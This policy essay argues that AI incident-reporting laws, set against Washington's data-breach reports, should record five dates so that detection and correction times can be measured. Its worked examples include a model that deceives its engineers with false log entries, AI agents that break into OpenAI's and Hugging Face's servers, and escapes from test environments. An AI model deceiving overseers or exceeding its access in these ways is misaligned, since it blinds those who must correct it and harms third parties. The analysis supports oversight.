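The annual reports also depended on officials choosing to write them. The Washington attorney general's office noted in 2021 that the legislature had not instructed it to produce the reports or given it money to do so. A motivated agency can therefore compile timing statistics that the law doesn't mention, but it can also stop. The 2024 report has no section on breach life cycles, though the office now covers the subject on a web page with charts that it updates daily. If the charts ever disappear, outsiders can do their own calculations from the public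 dataset.

Publishing the dates has not stopped organisations from sending notices. The Washington State Attorney General's Office's *AG’s annual Data Breach Report recommends stronger protections for Washingtonians’ personal information* (November 2026) counts 197 breaches in the latest year. This only slightly weakens the argument that companies will report candidly only if their reports are confidential, because a breached organisation must also send affected residents a letter with the same dates and would gain little by hiding them from the attorney general. An AI developer usually does not have to send such a letter, so if its model deceives its own engineers, nobody outside the company may hear of it.

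### Where the comparison with frontier AI fails

The most obvious difference is the number of organisations. Washington receives notices from businesses, hospitals, schools and charities, so one careless organisation is a small part of the total. There are so few frontier developers that a change in one company's monitoring or legal advice could look like an industry-wide trend. Washington's averages were already easily skewed, even with 50 or 60 notices from many organisations.

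The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems may eventually come closer to Washington's in the number of reports they produce. They will cover many providers of hiring tools, medical software and other products, so there could be enough reports for useful statistics. But the rules do not require the dates that Washington collects or give the public comparable access to the reports.

The laws also differ in what they count as a failure. Washington requires a report of any breach that is reasonably likely to put consumers at risk of harm, even if nobody has yet misused the data. Suppose a thief copies the unencrypted Social Security numbers of 600 Washington residents from one of a company's servers and the weights of a frontier model from another. The company must notify Washington's attorney general about the Social Security numbers within 30 days of discovering the theft. California does not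 require a report about the weights unless the theft leads to death or injury.

This makes Washington's data less biased towards slow detection than California's AI reports are likely to be, but some bias remains. A hacker who stays in a network for six months will probably reach more people's records than one who is removed within an hour, so some breaches that organisations catch quickly will affect fewer than 500 residents and never appear in the dataset.

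A data breach is also usually easier to date than an AI failure, because an investigator can often find traces of the first unauthorized entry. A gradual loss of accuracy in an AI system leaves no such trace, and a harmful tendency may have existed since training but appeared only when someone used the system in a new way. Engineers could reasonably disagree about which day such a failure began, and a start-date column like the one in Washington's dataset could not resolve that disagreement.

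Ending a breach is also a more limited task than correcting a model. An organisation can lock out the intruder, restore its files and fix the vulnerability, and a competent outsider can check that work. Correcting a model can mean changing how a company trains and monitors its models, as it did for OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. Even an exact copy of Washington's form would not establish when that kind of work is finished.

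Breach laws may still provide some dates for AI failures that the AI laws miss. If an AI agent broke into a retailer's servers and took the unencrypted Social Security numbers of 600 Washington residents, the retailer would have to report when the intrusion began and when it found out. The AI developer might not have to report anything in California. The retailer's notice would show how quickly it detected the attack, but the developer might have detected it earlier, later or not at all. The dataset would also list the case as a cyberattack, with no column showing that the attacker was an AI agent.

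## Proposed changes to the rules

Since the Hugging Face breach, lawyers, state officials and OpenAI have asked for stronger rules on AI incidents. Most proposals concern which failures companies should report or how closely they should watch their models. Measuring detection and correction times also requires more dates in each report and a second report when the repair is finished. California could require both with a short amendment to SB 53, but a federal law could override it.

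### More incidents and a fuller second report

Arnold and Llerena propose requiring companies to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed. Companies would also have to report the events most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk, including those that are unexpected, indicate advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or expose failures of safety or security.

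A wider reporting duty would remove much of the bias that the harm requirement creates. In the earlier example of 100 faults, the 27 that companies reported had an average detection time of 84 days. If companies had to report 40 more of the faults they caught within two days, the reported average would fall to about 35 days, close to the true average of 30.

Arnold and Llerena also want regulators to be able to adjust the scope of reporting by rule, because some kinds of event may be less important to report once they are well understood. This would save effort but could make the figures misleading. Suppose companies report 30 failures a year: 20 escapes from test environments, each detected after two days, and 10 other failures, each detected after 50. The average is 18 days. If the regulator stops collecting reports of escapes, the average rises to 50 days, although no company has become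 slower at detecting failures. The regulator would have to recalculate the earlier years' averages without the escapes before comparing them with later ones.

If a full report would interfere with stopping an incident, Arnold and Llerena would require only a simple notice at first. A thorough report would follow when the incident was over or when officials asked for it. This suits timing data because a company often can't establish when a failure began or was corrected until late in its investigation.

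They ask OpenAI for the time to detection and the time to mitigation, and also whether it had seen similar incidents before and whether any harm was continuing. An honest answer about earlier incidents would have connected the nine-day detection time for the break-in with the activity that OpenAI staff noticed in May. But "mitigation" could mean only containment, and if a report is due once an incident is over, a company that leaves the cause in place might never file one.

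European records could fill some gaps in American ones. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with countries outside the EU under confidentiality agreements. US officials might then learn when an incident began, even if no American law required the company to report it.

### Monitoring models before release

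OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defines such an incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

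The definition improves on most of SB 53's categories because the word "could" would extend it to failures that a company stops before they do harm. But it would leave out cases where a model deceives its own developer or a thief copies a model's weights. It would probably also leave out the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own server in June, so a record of the July breach might begin only on 11 July, when the agents took data from Hugging Face.

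Monitoring would make it easier to tell when a failure began, because it leaves logs. It would not necessarily speed up detection, since OpenAI's staff did not understand the early alert from their monitoring tool in June. The request also seeks stronger cybersecurity during development, but published accounts of it do not mention any extra dates for incident reports.

Cost is the main objection to compulsory monitoring. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the expense could protect established developers from newer competitors, but that the protections might still be necessary. Requiring companies to report dates would be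 much cheaper, because they would have to work out the dates only after a failure, rather than monitor every training run.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the California, New York and Illinois laws, supports mandatory transparency on the grounds that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This is an argument against a law that specifies how companies must monitor their models, since monitoring tools may be obsolete in two years. It hardly applies to a law that requires companies to report when they detected a failure, because the meaning of a detection date won't change.

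### California's plans for 2027

The Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote says California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also lists how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape the state's management of AI risk for years. Michael Chen, who also co-wrote the report, now works at Cal OES, so the advice may well reach the office that receives the incident reports.

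Choosing which reports to investigate could bias the timing data even if every company filed promptly. Suppose Cal OES receives 12 reports with missing dates but has enough staff to investigate only six. If it chooses the six most harmful failures, the complete dates it obtains will probably be mostly for those that went unnoticed longest. It could instead investigate the four most harmful and two chosen at random from the other eight. Counting each randomly chosen case four times would give an unbiased, though rough, estimate of the average for all 12.

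A state report published on 18 November, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends more incident reporting, but how useful the incident reports are for timing data will depend on the wording of a bill. After a quick first read, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the reporting proposals very close to what he would have recommended, and added that a lot depends on the details of the legislative text (Governor of California, *What they are saying*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the Legislature on "full incident reporting" from January, so lawmakers may soon have a chance to add the missing dates.

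Other parts of the state's plan could produce dates indirectly. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, says the report calls for evaluators who work inside AI companies and for the state to have the power to require corrective action. An evaluator inside a company might see when its staff first recognised a failure. If the state ordered a repair, officials would have to decide when the company had completed it, which would give them a correction date. The Governor of California also proposes emergency shutdowns, which would give a containment date but not a correction date. These powers would probably affect only a few severe cases.

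California has also recently enacted laws that set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors. These organisations and auditors could check a sample of reported dates against companies' logs and messages. If most of the sampled dates were right, researchers could place more trust in the rest.

### If federal rules replace state reports

Developers may follow a federal reporting rule instead of California's if Cal OES has designated the federal rule as substantially equivalent or stricter. According to the text on Counsel Stack, even a federal guidance document can qualify, but only if it is meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that tells Cal OES it will follow the federal rule and then breaks it violates California law, so the state can still punish the developer even if the reports go elsewhere.

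Each developer that switches to the federal rule could change the state's figures. Suppose four developers report three failures each per year. Two of them take 10 days to detect a failure and two take 100, for an average of 55. If the two slow developers switch, Cal OES receives six reports with an average of 10 days. Its annual summary could then make detection look more than five times as fast as before. Cal OES would know who had switched, but SB 53 does not require it to mention this in the summary.

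The equivalence test could also help. California requires only one date, so a federal rule that asked for one date could presumably qualify. If California required five, Cal OES could argue that a rule with only one was no longer equivalent, and would then have to revoke the designation. The amendment should state explicitly that a rule with only one date is not equivalent, because "substantially equivalent" leaves room for dispute.

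Congress could go further and override the state laws. In June, a bipartisan group of representatives released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the suspension could cover the three state laws on frontier developers. The draft would also create a federal duty to report critical safety incidents, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* calls the draft's prospects uncertain.

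A single national set of incident reports could be better for research than separate state sets, because researchers would not have to match duplicates. But they could not use it to measure detection times if the federal form left out the detection date.

The changeover could also permanently bias the state records. Suppose the suspension began on 1 July 2027, six months after New York's reporting duty starts. A failure that began in March would be in New York's records if it was discovered in April, but not if it was discovered in September. Researchers can usually correct this bias by waiting for the later reports. Here those reports would never reach the state, so its last few months of data would always make detection look too fast. A federal regulator could prevent this by collecting reports of failures that began before the changeover and combining them with the state records.

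In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides state laws so broadly. With a narrower override, one federal report could satisfy every state, and states could still ask for dates that the federal form omits.

The federal government could also challenge the state laws without a new act of Congress. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains that a December 2025 executive order created a task force to do this. *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), by the consultancy KPMG, says it is unclear whether letting developers follow federal rules instead would protect the state laws from such challenges.

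### Five dates and a closing report

Modest changes have the best chance of becoming law. CSIS found that the strictest state bills on frontier AI failed, while those closer to industry practice passed. For example, California's lawmakers added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it.

The smallest amendment that would make both detection time and correction time measurable is to replace "the date of the critical safety incident" with five dates: onset, detection, legal discovery, containment and correction. Legal discovery is when the developer discovered that the failure was a reportable incident, and the reporting deadline is counted from then. The other four terms mean the same as in the hiring example. The form should explain that a failure can begin before it harms anyone.

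The dates of onset, detection and correction are enough to calculate both intervals. Also recording the dates of legal discovery and containment guards against wrong entries. Without them, a company might report the day a committee met as the detection date, or the day it switched a system off as the correction date.

The developer would also explain its detection date by stating what somebody recognised that day, how they recognised it, and what earlier warnings the company had. For the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI could have entered 20 July as the detection date, because that was when it linked its own investigation to the attack, and listed the alert of 27 June as an earlier warning. A researcher who thought the alert should count as detection could then recalculate using 27 June.

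Companies will not always know the exact dates, so the form should accept a range or "unknown." For containment and correction, it should also accept "not yet," so that officials can tell a step that is unfinished from one the company forgot to report.

If SB 53's optional amended reports became compulsory, developers would have to correct wrong dates, but they would have no deadline for doing so. The amendment to the law should therefore also require developers to file a closing report within, say, 60 days of correcting an AI failure. Until they filed it, they would have to confirm every three months that the case was still open. Large frontier developers already send summaries of their internal risk assessments to the state about that often, so they could include the confirmation in those.

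A company that retires a faulty model instead of repairing it should close the case with the retirement date and state that it made no repair. If a fault returns after a supposed correction, the company should reopen the original case and keep the first detection date.

The earlier case of the deceptive model shows how the two reports would work together. The containment date and the uncertainty about onset are new details.

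| Date | First report, filed 14 June | Closing report, filed 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Between 24 April and 1 May | 1 May, confirmed from backup logs |
| Detection | 22 May, when an engineer found false log entries | 22 May |
| Legal discovery | 12 June | 12 June |
| Containment | 23 May, when the developer withdrew the model from internal work | 23 May |
| Correction | Not yet | 30 June |

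The first report gives a detection time of 21 to 28 days, and the closing report narrows this to 21 days. The correction time is 39 days. Under the present law, a researcher who knew only the onset date of 1 May and the filing date of 14 June would have calculated a detection time of 29 to 44 days, which does not include the true figure of 21.

California's legislature would have to pass this amendment, but New York's DIGIT could probably get most of the same information by making a rule about follow-up reports. The European Commission could add separate detection and correction dates to its forms. Companies would have a stronger duty to supply these dates if the Code of Practice, and eventually the AI Act, also listed them.

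Requiring the five dates would still leave out failures that companies never have to report. At little extra cost, the rules could also require a quarterly list of the failures that a developer caught before they did harm, giving only the type of failure, the five dates and the basis for the detection date. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and aggregate some reports. A list without company names would fit that suggestion, but a single average per company would not let researchers separate different kinds of failure or correct for late reports.

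### Objections

More paperwork could distract engineers during an emergency. To limit this, the first report could be almost empty, with "unknown" beside every date the company had not established. Most of the work would come after the danger had passed, when the company would presumably be investigating the causes anyway. Lawyers might still spend days arguing over a detection date that could appear in a lawsuit. A rule that filing is not an admission of wrongdoing, like the one the European Commission applies to its form, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

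A more serious worry is that companies will stop looking for faults. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies have an incentive to skip them or do them badly. Detection figures could create a similar incentive. Suppose two developers each have ten faults that have gone unnoticed for 200 days. If one searches its old records and reports all ten it finds, while the other doesn't search and reports nothing, the first will look much worse even though it was more careful.

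Stating the basis for detection solves part of this problem. If the careful developer reports that it found the faults in a deliberate search of old records, analysts can separate them from faults found through routine monitoring or outside complaints. This makes the comparison fairer but gives the other developer no reason to start searching, which a minimum monitoring requirement like the one OpenAI proposed would do. Random audits would also help, because a developer that expected outsiders to find its faults would have more reason to look for them first.

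Companies may also try to improve their figures without improving their work. Publishing both intervals limits the benefit of claiming a later detection date, because doing so shortens the time from detection to correction but lengthens the time from onset to detection. Claiming a later onset date is more tempting because it shortens both the time to detection and the fault's total duration. An auditor could check the claimed onset against the developer's release history and the model's older outputs.

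A company could also rush a superficial repair. If the state publishes correction times in bands and one band ends at 30 days, managers may press engineers to declare a fault corrected on day 29. Reopening the case when the fault returns would expose some of these repairs, though a rare fault might not reappear for months. The state could reduce the temptation by penalising companies for reporting false dates but not for taking a long time to correct faults. Even then, customers and investors who see the published times might reward companies for fast repairs that do not last.
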